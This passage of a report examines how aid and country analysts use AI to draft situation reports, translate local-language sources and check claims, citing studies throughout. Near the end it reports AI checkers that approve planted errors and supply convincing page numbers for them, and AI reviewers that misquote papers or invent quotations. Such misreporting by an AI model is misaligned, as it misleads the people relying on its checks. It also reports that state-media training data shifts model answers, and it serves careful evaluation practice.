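| Puebla earthquake, 2017 | 14 | 48 | 21.0% | 36.2% |
| Kerala floods, 2018 | 7 | 20 | 21.9% | 39.0% |

Puebla and Kerala had only eight pairs of same-day reports each, so the main evidence comes from the other three disasters, Idai, Irma and Maria. For these, the AI reports reproduced between 5.4 and 11.0 per cent of official figures. The share was higher for deaths, injuries and missing people in Irma (52 per cent) and Idai (33 per cent), but was only 12.5 per cent in Maria.

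The last column explains most of the gap. More than 80 per cent of the official figures for the three main disasters had no match in the day's tweets, so a stronger model could not have recovered the figures from them. People post about a flooded street or a missing relative, but rarely about how many households received water purification tablets. OCHA lists government agencies, donors and relief organisations among the sources for its situation reports, and a drafting tool needs access to the same sources.

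Number matching also makes mistakes, because "12" may mean deaths in one text and trucks in another. Kumar checked a sample by hand. Of 50 official figures that the software had marked as absent from the tweets, 45 were absent, but only four of the 25 it had matched meant the same thing in both places. If those error rates hold for Idai, about 11 per cent of its official figures were in the tweets, though with such small samples the true share could be half or double that. The figures in the AI reports were easier to trace, with 24 of 25 matches correct. The models were mostly repeating numbers from the tweets. If no official report contains such a number, it is unverified but may still be true.

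Provenance was the most consistent weakness. In all 12 of Kumar's comparisons, which used four judges for Idai and two for each of the other disasters, the AI reports were less likely than the professional reports to give details such as their date, issuing organisation and place in a series. The gap ranged from 0.20 to 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1. Tweets do not contain this information and a model could only invent it, so the issuing office has to add it. Other gaps varied more. In Luna's ratings, the AI reports covered displacement much less often than the professional reports did for Idai, but slightly more often for Irma.

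The study covers only English-language tweets, and its collection holds about 77,000 of some 24 million, so other posts may have contained more official figures. Both models came from one developer, and one of them proposed the labels behind the schema, so the schema might favour that model's reports. Kumar was the only person to check the judges' scores, and agreed with Gemini on 91 of 100 items. No practitioners used the reports, and the models had no official documents to work from.

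The source limit would matter much less if a system were given official documents. The ISI Foundation's system, for example, works from humanitarian documents and news, but Decostanzi and colleagues acknowledge that it reads only text and excludes tables, images and map data, where humanitarian reports often put their figures. They also leave a separate evaluation of quantitative questions to future work, so it is unclear how many official figures such a system would reproduce.

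### Automatic quality scores

Organisations often use automatic scores to compare tools because human review is slow and expensive. Kumar tested three of these scores on text about Cyclone Idai and Hurricanes Irma and Maria, and none reliably tracked completeness.

ROUGE-L measures how much a text's word sequences overlap with those of a reference report. Its correlation with completeness was positive for some of the three disasters and negative for others, and never significant. BERTScore compares the meaning of words in the two texts. More complete reports tended to get lower BERTScores, with correlations between −0.43 and −0.47, partly because longer reports covered more items but resembled the reference less. For Idai, the correlation was still −0.25 after Kumar controlled for length. The third score was a model's rating of usefulness, clarity, organisation and credibility. It rose with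 completeness for Idai and fell for the two hurricanes, but not significantly in any case.

These scores can affect which tools people build. LT4CPR's *Shared Task* is a competition to generate situation reports from social media posts. According to Kumar, it ranks entries by the average of BERTScore and a similar measure, BLEURT. He did not test BLEURT or the competition's own reference reports, so the ranking may be better than his results imply, but an agency choosing a tool should still not rely on it. When the agency tests tools on past cases, as described earlier, it can also count how many same-day official figures the drafts get right.

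Figures for agreement between an AI judge and people can also overstate how well the judge performs. Decostanzi and colleagues report that their AI judge matched 70 per cent of human verdicts on the relevance of answers, which they call high agreement. But people rated 86 per cent of the answers relevant, so if both figures describe the same answers, a judge that rated every answer relevant would have matched people more often.

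### Finding omissions

AI judges are especially weak at noticing what a text leaves out. *AbsenceBench* (2025) found that language models performed poorly at identifying passages missing from a document. The best recent evidence comes from medicine, where AI tools draft notes of consultations. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight designs of AI judge could give the lower score to the faulty note in pairs that differed by one error, which guessing would achieve half the time. The judges succeeded in 79 to 94 per cent of pairs when the error was added or altered content, but in only 50 to 63 per cent when a fact was missing.

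Judges probably miss omissions in clinical notes because there is no text to examine, and the same applies to country briefs. Asking "Is anything important missing?" therefore achieves little. Listing the facts in the source and then looking for each one in the draft works better. When Fox and colleagues had a model do this in a single step, it flagged 36.9 per cent of notes with omissions and 6.2 per cent of complete ones. A version with separate steps flagged 24.6 and 2.7 per cent respectively, and it named the missing fact.

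Suppose 30 of 100 drafts leave out something important. The single-step check would flag about 11 of them and miss 19, and it would also wrongly flag four drafts that have no such omission. It is useful alongside a human reader but cannot replace one. Human readers also miss omissions. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages caught only a quarter to a third of the planted errors, with similar rates for omissions and false statements.

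For a country brief, the checker can use the same method by hand:

1. Before reading the draft, go through the main sources and list what the decision-maker needs to know, including warnings about the data.
2. Look for each item in the draft and mark it as present, partial or absent.
3. For each absent item that is in the sources, add it or record why it is unnecessary.
4. If the sources do not cover a subject the reader needs, write "no information" in the brief and look for another source.

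The list should come from the original sources, because an earlier professional summary may have gaps of its own. Fox and colleagues compared 98 reference notes written by clinicians with transcripts of the same consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. Defining "important" in writing also helps. When two advanced models graded the importance of the same details, they agreed little more than they would by chance, but two models from different developers agreed fairly well when given written criteria.

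An omission is harder to catch when the source states a fact twice and the draft keeps only one mention. Both list-based methods failed on notes where a fact was missing from its proper place but appeared elsewhere. A situation report might give a displacement total without qualification in the headline and describe it as preliminary only in an annex. Software would probably find the warning and mark it as present, but most readers would never see it. The checker should therefore look for each warning next to the figure it qualifies.

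A fixed template can make gaps easier to see. In *AbsenceBench*, models did substantially better when a placeholder marked where text was missing. A template with a field for every required item has a similar effect, as long as the tool is required to write "no information" where the sources have none. The checker still has to verify the completed fields, since a model may fill a gap with a plausible guess.

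Kumar's 15 items are a reasonable start for such a template, but they reflect what 56 professional reports on one cyclone usually contained, and 44 of those reports came from OCHA. The list has no separate item for protection from violence and abuse or for uncertainty about figures. An agency would need to add both, along with subjects specific to the decision, such as sanctions or the treatment of a minority.

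Software can also learn from past reports what to include. *OmitEHR* (2026) describes a tool trained on summaries that clinicians wrote before AI use became widespread. It predicts which sentences in a patient's record a clinician would have included and lists those that the AI summary does not cover. Across 25 hospital admissions, it found an average of 5.6 omissions per summary that at least one of two doctors confirmed as meaningful, while a method based on language models found 3.3. An aid agency could train a similar tool on its archive of situation reports, but the tool would learn the writers' habits as well as their judgement. If staff had routinely left out estimates that a host government had not authorised, the tool would not flag those omissions.

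## Checking research in local languages

Checking a draft against its source works only if the checker can understand the source. When the source is a Hausa radio bulletin, an official who knows only English can confirm that the link opens, but not that the bulletin supports the claim. AI translation makes such sources much easier to use, so assessments may cite more sources that their authors and reviewers cannot understand.

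### Where errors enter

Information can pass through six steps between a local report and an English brief. The examples below illustrate what can go wrong at each step and do not come from documented AI failures.

| Step | What can go wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Search | The query misses other spellings of a place name | English reports use both "El Fasher" and "Al Fasher", and Arabic ones الفاشر |
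| Retrieval | An English question brings up English passages and leaves out local ones | The software fetches a news agency's rewrite of a ministry statement instead of the Arabic original |
| Transcription | Software that turns speech or a scan into text drops a short word | In Hausa, "Ba su kai hari ba" means "They did not attack", and the denial depends on the word "ba" |
| Translation | A date keeps its number but loses its calendar | The Ethiopian year 2018 ran from September 2025 to September 2026 |
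| Interpretation | The reader does not know what a political term refers to | During the 2020–2022 war in Tigray, Ethiopian officials called the Tigray People's Liberation Front "the junta", which sounds like a military government |
| Summary | The attribution disappears | Burmese can mark a statement as hearsay with one syllable at the end, and without it a rumour reads as a fact |

Some problems of interpretation remain even if the translation is perfect. Officials in Myanmar often call the Rohingya "Bengalis", which implies that they are foreigners. If a translation keeps "Bengalis", a reader may think the text is about migrants from Bangladesh, but substituting "Rohingya" hides the speaker's position. The brief should keep the original term and explain it.

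Local records can also be hard to process even before translation. An employee of UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, told Edwards and colleagues that Palestinian documents lack a standard format, which made it harder to extract key information from some of them with AI.

### Accuracy by language

Strong commercial models have recently been tested on some crisis languages, including Hausa and Amharic. *AfriScience-MT* (Abdulmumin, Gwadabe and colleagues, 2026) used plain-language summaries of scientific papers that professionals had translated from English into six African languages. It scored the models' translations with a version of COMET, software that predicts how people would rate a translation. Higher scores are better, but a score of 69 does not mean that 69 per cent of the sentences are correct.

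*AfrIFact* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested a task closer to checking citations. Models read a claim and a document, in English or one of ten African languages, and decided whether the document supported the claim, refuted it or did not contain enough information. The table gives results for models that received no worked examples. In the claim-checking test, the model also received the relevant evidence.

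| Test | English | Amharic | Hausa | Oromo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, translation into English (COMET) | – | 69.1 | 69.0 | – |
| GPT-5.4, translation from English (COMET) | – | 61.7 | 58.4 | – |
| GPT-5.2, claim checking (accuracy) | 97.5% | 89.7% | 86.5% | 80.2% |

Country researchers usually need translation into English, which GPT-5.4 did better than translation out of it. But GPT-5.2 misjudged claims more than five times as often in Hausa as in English, and about eight times as often in Oromo. An agency that has tested its citation checker only on English sources therefore has little idea how many errors the checker will miss in Oromo sources. Newer models may have narrowed these gaps.

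A few sample translations can help a weaker model translate better. When Abdulmumin and colleagues put ten in the prompt, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's score for Amharic into English rose from 58.7 to 69.3. They also warn that some open models seemed to produce fluent text that strayed from the original but scored well on COMET, an automated measure of translation quality. A reader who sees only the English version could also mistake fluent text for an accurate translation.

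Results in one language are a poor guide to results in another. Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation*, asked speakers to rate 50 sentences that GPT-4o Mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash translated from English. Average scores were 4.0 to 4.5 out of 5 for Hausa but 1.0 to 2.2 for Fongbe, a language of Benin. Claude scored highest for Hausa on all five automatic measures, but the human raters preferred GPT-4o Mini. With three raters per language, that preference is uncertain, but it is a reason for agencies to have speakers rate a sample before choosing a tool by its automatic score.

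Performance also varies by task. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) found that Gemini 2.0 sorted Amharic texts by topic about as well as English ones, but that every model it covers did better in English than on average across African languages. Good topic labels on Amharic reports are therefore weak evidence that a model will translate or summarise those reports well.

Translation results for Dari and Tigrinya are worse, though they come mostly from smaller models. *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios* (Ticona and Anastasopoulos, 2026) tested four open-weight systems, which aid groups can run on their own computers, on COVID-19 texts in 30 languages. It measured how closely the wording matched a human translation and treated scores below 20 as a sign of substantial information loss. Several systems scored below 15 for Dari and Tigrinya.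 One of the four was a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, so these results do not show how well the leading commercial models translate.

Ticona and Anastasopoulos also wrote 100 crisis scenarios, had them translated into 29 languages, and compared how people and models judged their urgency. People's ratings stayed consistent across languages, but a model's rating of the same scenario could range from "Not Urgent" to "Critical" depending on the language. The translations in their main example came from a machine, so translation errors may explain part of the variation. Either way, an agency that let such a model sort incoming messages could put a village at the bottom of the list because of the language its residents used.

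Two studies of Tigrinya show how limited testing can be. *LLM Probe* (2026) tested only small open models and measured translation from English into Tigrinya, whereas a foreign analyst needs translation from Tigrinya into English. *Low-Resource English-Tigrinya MT* (2025) provides 4,000 test sentences, of which 1,500 come from religious websites and 1,200 from news. A model could therefore do well on the religious sentences but still mistranslate terms that matter in a conflict assessment, such as the name of a militia.

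A language with many speakers can still be poorly represented in training data. Pashto has around 45 to 55 million speakers but rates only 1 on a 0-to-5 scale of digital resources, according to *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026). Neither *AfriScience-MT* nor *AfrIFact* covers Pashto, Dari, Somali, Burmese or Tigrinya, so an agency working in those languages cannot use their scores and should test its own tool on real local reports.

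Real reports may also be harder to translate than the test sentences. The texts in *AfriScience-MT* and the COVID-19 collection are human translations from English, so a model translating them back is working with ideas and sentences that were first expressed in English. A Hausa reporter writing for neighbours has no reason to explain local titles, places or nicknames. None of the translation studies described here tested speech recognition, although radio is often the main local source.

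Evidence on summaries is mixed. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey of earlier research, cites work in which summaries were less faithful to the original in languages with few digital resources. But it cites a study of 30 languages that found no notable link between a language's digital resources and how often models made things up. In another study, models fabricated least in Swahili and Yoruba, probably because they often answered "I don't know". Such answers are safer than fabrications but still leave the analyst without the information.

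*AraHalluEval* (2025) compared Arabic AI summaries with the original articles by hand. The best model, Allam, averaged 0.215 on a score that combines factual errors with departures from the source, where lower is better. Even its summaries needed checking against the articles.

### Why agencies translate with AI and still review the result

For its humanitarian evaluation, UNFPA chose NotebookLM partly because it works with Google Translate. Four of the 15 countries studied were French-speaking and three were Spanish-speaking, so a team that relied on English documents would have neglected nearly half of its sample. UNFPA reports that AI allowed evidence to shape the findings "on equal terms" when it might otherwise have received lower priority.

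UNFPA does not report how often its conclusions drew on French or Spanish documents, so it is unclear whether those documents carried equal weight. But the benefit is plausible, because models handle both languages well and evaluators checked the outputs against the sources. The same approach would be much riskier for interviews in Tigrinya.

ACCORD and CARE International UK still have people review AI translations because the tools can produce Anglicised phrasing or unnatural syntax, particularly in some languages. Another non-profit, which mainly uses AI to help its own staff understand documents, told Edwards and colleagues that AI translation can lose cultural nuance and emotional meaning. Edwards and colleagues report that professional translation remains the standard for public or high-stakes texts.

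These are sensible reasons for review, but they mostly concern how a text reads, and the more dangerous mistakes in a country assessment are those that read well. An editor will notice an awkward sentence, but "displaced" looks normal even where the source says "affected". A translation made for internal use can also end up in high-stakes work. A researcher may translate an article just to understand it, and a colleague may later quote that translation in a document for asylum caseworkers. Labelling every AI translation as unreviewed would make this less likely.

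### Thin and manipulated local media

Even an accurate translation can repeat a false report. The risk is greatest where few outlets cover a subject, a gap researchers call a "data void", because one outlet can dominate the search results. For a remote district, the only recent pages might come from a state broadcaster and websites that copied it. An AI synthesis could then cite four pages that all depend on one official's statement.

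The best-studied example of deliberate flooding is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports that the network has more than 190 sites and published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. TildeOpen's developers excluded the network from their model's training data. The sites mostly republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

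Researchers disagree about how often chatbots repeat this material. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33 per cent of answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, object that NewsGuard did not publish all its questions, chose obscure ones, and included in its count some answers that flagged a claim as disinformation. In their own test of four chatbots, only 5 per cent of 416 answers supported false claims, and 8 per cent cited Pravda sites.

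Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, also found lower rates in a much larger study. They put 6,000 questions about Ukraine to five models and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Fewer than 10 per cent aligned with Kremlin narratives, even when the questions came from propaganda themes, and the rate was lower still for ordinary questions. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports that in NewsGuard's later work with the American broadcaster NPR, chatbots also mostly debunked Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods, although the AI summaries above search results did worse.

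Chatbots cite state sources more often than they repeat those sources' claims. In *Talking points*, Maristany de las Casas (2025) tested four chatbots in five European languages and found that 18 per cent of 300 answers cited sources attributed to the Russian state. The share was 11 per cent for neutral questions and 24 per cent for questions that demanded support for a pro-Russian view. Only two links led to the Pravda network. ChatGPT also cited an article by the state broadcaster RT reposted on an Azerbaijani website, which a list of banned domains might not have caught.

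These studies show that the 33 per cent figure is a poor estimate for ordinary use, but the lower rates they found may understate the risk for country analysts. In Alyukov and colleagues' test, all 34 answers that cited Pravda sites came from narrow questions about details that reputable media had barely covered. An analyst who asks which armed group controls a particular village is asking that kind of question. The war in Ukraine also receives far more international coverage than most conflicts. The tests by Alyukov and colleagues and Maristany de las Casas used only European languages, so they do not show how often AI repeats propaganda in Hausa or Burmese.

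State media can also influence a model through its training data, even when the model retrieves no documents. Waight, Yang and colleagues compared answers about governments across 37 countries in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*. Where media freedom was low, answers in the local language were more favourable to the government than answers in English. This is a correlation, but their work on China supports a causal explanation. When they further trained Llama 2, an older model, on just 6,400 documents from state-coordinated media, its answers in Chinese became more favourable to the government nearly 80 per cent of the time.

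Searching in the local language is still worthwhile because it can find reports that no English page mentions. Asking a chatbot in that language for its overall judgement of the government is riskier. Analysts can ask the same question in English and treat any difference between the answers as a reason to check the sources. The difference alone does not show which answer is right, since English-language coverage has its own biases.

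### Checking a decisive passage

Suppose a Hausa radio station's website reports, "Ba su kai hari ba, in ji gwamna" ("They did not attack, according to the governor"), and an AI synthesis turns this into "There was no attack." The synthesis presents the governor's denial as an established fact, even though every word of the translation may have been correct.

A checker can work through four steps:

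1. **Keep the original beside the translation.** The source log should hold the Hausa sentence, the sentences around it, the English version and the name of the tool or person that translated it. The surrounding text should show who "they" are. For audio, the log also needs the recording and the time at which the sentence occurs, because the transcript may be wrong.
2. **Have a speaker check it.** The speaker should translate the passage before seeing the AI version, which might otherwise influence them. They should look closely at names, numbers, dates, negation, attribution and words for ethnic or political groups. Someone from the region is more likely to recognise a local nickname, but may have ties to one side, so a contested term may need a second reader.
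3. **Search again in the original language.** The checker or speaker tries local spellings, older place names and dates in the local calendar, and looks for later corrections or denials.
4. **Ask a local source.** "What happened in the town on Tuesday?" is a better question than "Is it true that there was no attack?" because it does not suggest an answer. The checker should also ask how the person knows, since they may have heard the same radio bulletin. If contact could put someone in danger, it is better to leave the claim unconfirmed.

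In this case, the brief could read, "The governor denied that the group had attacked." If a resident who was there describes an attack, the brief should give both accounts and state who provided each.

The second search matters because AI retrieval often favours documents in the language of the question. Azime and colleagues tested search models on a collection of the same health documents in English and ten African languages. Scores fell by roughly 50 to 70 per cent when the models had to find the relevant documents in every language, not only the language of the query. Plain keyword matching did better than any of the newer search models at finding evidence within African-language articles on culture and news. A speaker of the language with a good list of search terms may therefore find evidence that an AI tool missed.

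Staff who have no speaker of the language available sometimes ask the model to translate its English version back into the original language. This can reveal a missing sentence or a changed number, but a match is weak evidence that the translation is correct. If the model mistranslates an Amharic word for "affected" as "displaced", it may translate "displaced" back into the same Amharic word. The term "junta" could also come back unchanged even if English readers misunderstand it.

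A mismatch is hard to interpret too. Models generally translate out of English less well than into it, so translating the text back may introduce an error that the English version did not contain. Comparing the two texts also requires someone who reads the original language, and that person could have checked the English translation directly.

Having another model make the comparison solves only part of the problem. Across 70 language pairs, *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) found that AI models agreed with human annotators about translation errors less than the annotators agreed with one another on most measures. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), AI and human verdicts on the safety of chatbot answers differed by 8.9 per cent in Farsi, a close relative of Dari, and by 18.9 per cent in Japanese.

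A more useful shortcut is to have a second system, from a different developer, independently translate the original into English. If one version has "attacked" and the other "did not attack", the checker knows to send that sentence to a speaker of the language first. Both versions may still be wrong when they agree, because models from different companies learn from much of the same text.

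## Deciding what to check when staff time is short

Checking a Hausa passage with a Hausa speaker and a local source can easily take an hour, and checking even an ordinary claim against an English source takes several minutes. Few teams can check every sentence they issue this way, and AI produces sentences much faster than people can check them.

### Faster drafting, fewer checks

Suppose a team receives ten AI-written drafts a day, each with 200 claims, and needs four minutes to check a claim. Checking everything would take:

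10 × 200 × 4 minutes = 8,000 minutes ≈ 133 hours

Three analysts who each spend six hours a day on checking have 18 hours between them, enough to check 270 of the 2,000 claims, or 13.5 per cent. Checking them all would take 23 analysts.

Before the team adopted AI, if the same three analysts received two drafts a day, they could check 270 of the 400 claims, or about two thirds. They now do the same amount of checking, but there are five times as many claims. The real decline in checking may be steeper, because people who write a document have to read the sources, whereas someone who receives a finished draft may not open any.

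AI can also increase the share of claims that analysts check. If it saves three hours per document and the team still issues only two documents a day, analysts gain six hours a day, enough to check another 90 claims and raise the share to 90 per cent. The outcome depends mostly on whether managers use the saved time for checking or for more documents.

There is little evidence about how aid workers use the time AI saves them. *How are humanitarians using AI in 2026?* (Parkinson, 2026) reports that 65 per cent of aid workers surveyed in January 2026 said AI had made operations more efficient, up 18 points from 2025, but this does not show what they did with the time. Vinck and Pham, in *Humanitarian artificial intelligence begins before the model*, call AI "the technology of humanitarian austerity" because it promises to help fewer people do more work. If they are right, much of the saved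 time will go into covering for absent colleagues.

### The chance of finding an error

If an analyst has time to check only 20 claims and picks them at random, the chance of finding an error depends on the share of claims that are wrong (e), the chance that the analyst recognises a wrong claim (s), and the number of claims checked (n).

A single check reveals an error only if the claim is wrong and the checker notices, which has a probability of es. It reveals nothing with a probability of 1 − es. If the checks are independent, all n of them reveal nothing with a probability of (1 − es)^n, so the chance of finding at least one error is:

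P = 1 − (1 − es)^n

The table gives the results for a draft in which 5 per cent of the claims are wrong. The three analysts can check 27 claims per draft.

| Claims checked | Checker recognises every error (s = 1) | Checker recognises 70% (s = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 64% | 51% |
| 27 | 75% | 62% |
| 60 | 95% | 88% |

With 20 checks and s = 0.7, the analyst would find nothing wrong in nearly half of such drafts, although each contains about ten errors. When the analyst does find an error, most of the others remain, because even a perfect checker would find only one of the ten on average. Finding an error is therefore a reason to check more of the draft as well as correct that claim.

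Random checks are much less likely to find a rare error. If one claim among 200 is a fabrication, 20 random checks have only a 10 per cent chance of finding it, or 7 per cent if the checker might fail to recognise it. For a 90 per cent chance, even a checker who always recognised it would have to check 180 claims. Random checks are a reasonable way to learn that a draft is generally unreliable, but they will probably miss one invented attack in an otherwise accurate brief.

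### How well people recognise errors

In practice, s depends on the kind of error. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 people ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure presented as an AI's but prepared by the researchers, and participants had to decide whether it was correct. The researchers scored the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong figure. The last column below applies their results to 20 random checks of a draft in which 5 per cent of claims have that kind of error.

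| Type of error | Share that people caught | Chance of finding one in 20 checks |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelt or invented figure, such as one with confused digits | 82% | 57% |
| Real figure from the wrong year or category | 77% | 54% |
| Figure that did not meet the task's definitions | 31% | 27% |

The third type is most like confusing people "affected" by a flood with people "displaced" by it. To spot it, a reader has to understand what the number should measure, and the participants were members of the public who had been given a short tutorial. A country analyst should do better, but the three types probably rank in the same order for analysts.

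Half of the participants had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a figure. They rejected fewer wrong figures than the others, but also fewer correct ones, so the two groups were about equally accurate. An agency that makes its checkers fill in a long form for every error may therefore hear about fewer errors. A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth had no clear effect, perhaps because it was small. People who viewed AI favourably missed more errors than sceptics did.

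Beck and colleagues gave everyone a suggested figure, so their experiment does not show how many mistakes people would make unaided. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) comes closer to isolating automation bias. Its participants, from the US Military Academy and the general public, first identified something themselves, then saw advice and could change their answer. They switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of cases in one group and 9.0 per cent in the other. The design could not test whether people overlook things that the AI fails to mention.

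In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021), medical specialists labelled conditions in clinical notes, some with automatic suggestions and some without. Everyone who worked without suggestions labelled a blood clot in the heart, compared with 46 per cent of those who had them. The specialists with suggestions often corrected wrong ones but looked less hard for conditions that the software had missed, and they believed they had been more thorough. An analyst who starts from an AI draft could just as easily fail to notice that a paragraph on a religious minority is missing.

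Experts seem to resist bad advice better than the public, at least when they know the task. Nine of the studies in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. Three others gave experts realistic work, and their evidence of bias was much weaker. All four studies that found no bias also used experts on suitable tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the size of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. It also cites an experiment with 2,784 participants, but this is evidently the one by Beck and colleagues, so the report does not separately confirm their result.

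*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work, reports that earlier experiments found conflicting effects of time pressure on automation bias, and that the effect may depend on the task. A deadline's clearer effect is to reduce the number of claims staff can check.

Many people do not open the sources an AI cites. In a user study in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), people clicked on ChatGPT's references about 12 per cent of the time and hovered over them about 22 per cent of the time. They paid even less attention to the other chatbots' references. Their satisfaction was still high. In *AI Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce* (2026), a workplace survey about a human resources tool, 52 per cent of respondents never or rarely clicked the sources. These users may have had less at stake than an analyst writing about a war.

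Some people see the need to check AI output as a defect in the product. Users of the State Department's StateChat said it saved them no time, partly because they had to verify its output. A respondent quoted in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) complained that checking "seems to defeat the purpose of AI".

### Cuts to staff and data

The illustrative team kept its three analysts, which may be optimistic. Humanitarian funding peaked in 2022 and had fallen 30 per cent, to $33 billion, by 2025 (Lilly and Pearson, *Hyper-Prioritisation No Longer Makes Sense. Here's Why*, 2026). *Global Funding Crisis Deepens* (2026), by the global health alliance PMNCH, cites an OECD projection that development aid as a whole will fall a further 6.9 per cent in 2026, the third annual fall in a row. In PMNCH's survey of partner organisations, 69 per cent had scaled back, suspended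 or closed programmes.

None of these figures counts the analysts and editors who check drafts. The loss of data is better documented, especially at the World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food agency, whose surveys feed into most assessments of hunger. The main account is *The Coming Humanitarian Data Drought*, a blog post from the Center for Global Development, an American think tank. A co-author directs food security analysis at WFP and argues for more funding, but WFP is well placed to count its own interviews.

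The left column of the table lists documented losses. The right column is inference, since none of the sources measures how many errors were missed because of the cuts.

| Documented loss | Plausible effect on checking |
|---|---|
| WFP's interviews fell from 1.1 million in 2024 to 800,000 in 2025 | Checkers have less evidence about any one district |
| The number of WFP offices with real-time monitoring fell from 35 in 2022 to 18 in 2025 | An old figure remains the newest available for longer |
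| WFP's data teams cut household survey rounds from two a year to one | A sudden change between rounds is easier to miss |
| Visits to markets fell by a third in 2025 | A wrong food price is harder to recognise |
| Fewer than half of the malnutrition surveys planned for Sudan in 2025 took place | There may be no second source for a malnutrition rate |

The inference is reasonable. When two agencies survey the same district, a checker can notice that a draft's figure is far from both. If only one agency still surveys it, the checker can confirm that the draft matches the survey but cannot tell whether the survey is wrong. In that case, s may be close to zero for errors already in the source, however many hours the team has.

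In one case, the cuts distorted a headline figure. WFP's global estimate of people facing acute hunger fell from 343 million in 2024 to 318 million in 2025. The Center for Global Development's *Congress*, a post urging American lawmakers to restore data systems, quotes WFP's explanation that the fall was "primarily due to reduced country coverage and data availability". A model could cite both totals correctly and wrongly report that hunger had eased. A checker could still catch this error, despite the missing data, by reading WFP's explanation.

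Analysts at FEWS NET, the US government's famine warning system, combine crop reports, market data and satellite images to predict food crises, often months ahead. According to NPR's *Whatever happened to the U.S. famine alert system* (2026), the Trump administration suspended the system in early 2025 and restored it six months later. In summer 2026 it paused reporting on Somalia, Afghanistan and Yemen, and on 31 August the State Department promised to resume in September. FEWS NET had also published nothing on hunger in Gaza since the previous autumn. Analysts who use FEWS NET therefore need to check whether it currently covers their country before they treat the lack of a warning as reassuring.

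The suspension also shows that people can fear harm before they have evidence of it. *Humanitarian data drought*, Pearls and Irritations' repost of a March 2025 article, quotes an expert on what losing the system would mean in practice. He said, "We don't know yet," but feared that officials would have no evidence for deciding where to send food. Refugees International (2026) points out that the cuts have also reduced the monitoring that would reveal their effects.

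More money would not solve every access problem. OCHA reports that aid workers were killed, injured and detained in 2025, and checkers cannot responsibly send someone into a town under fire to confirm a claim. Satellite images and mobile phone data can replace some visits. WFP used phone data to locate 70,000 newly displaced people, though such data may not show who made people leave.

Areas with little data can also look safer than they are. *What deploying AI in humanitarian response teaches us in practice* (Utkar, 2026) describes forecasting tools that sometimes gave low risk scores to places with few reports, though some of those places were among the most vulnerable. Utkar works for Omdena, a company that builds such tools, and so had little reason to exaggerate the problem. Analysts responded by flagging these regions for closer review. Checkers can do the same when a brief calls a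 district calm based on very few sources.

### Using AI to check

AI can help people check faster. In *Efficiency and Effectiveness of LLM-Based Summarization of Evidence in Crowdsourced Fact-Checking* (2025), online workers judged statements faster with AI summaries of the evidence than with the original evidence, and did about as well. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students each checked ten answers, and they were faster when a tool highlighted the facts an answer relied on. But *HoT* cites earlier research in which poor highlights reduced accuracy. A tool that takes the checker straight to the right paragraph could cut the four minutes per claim considerably, provided the checker still reads the surrounding text.

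Using AI to find the errors could save much more time. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI checker found 60 per cent of 90 mistakes that researchers had planted in scientific papers. In a separate sample of 60 papers, people confirmed 263 of its 316 flags, or 83 per cent. At those rates, the checker would find 60 of the 100 errors in the team's ten daily drafts, compared with 13 or 14 from 270 random checks. It would raise about 72 flags, which the analysts could review in five hours, leaving 13 hours for other checks.

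That is a strong argument for using AI, but it depends on how many false alarms the AI raises. The strictest of the citation checkers described earlier rejected three quarters of supported citations. If it rejected the same share of the 1,900 correct claims, the analysts would need 95 hours just to clear the false alarms.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested 11 AI systems on them. GPT-5.5 caught 71 errors and the weakest system caught 30. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. Litvak did not measure false alarms, but GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, which would take a person 34 hours to review at four minutes each. The 11 systems together made 3,641 comments, though many were presumably duplicates or about real faults in the original papers. Stronger models have appeared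 since these tests.

An AI checker can also approve errors and give convincing-looking evidence for them. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025), researchers deliberately put mistakes into a table of information from ten documents and asked a model to review it. The model approved nine of ten wrong publication dates. It also missed every entry moved to the wrong row or column, and gave page numbers to support them. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) records five cases in which AI reviewers misquoted a paper or made up a quotation. Staff should therefore open the source page even when the checker cites it.

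Asking a second model seems an obvious safeguard, but the two may make the same mistake. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim:

FA = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

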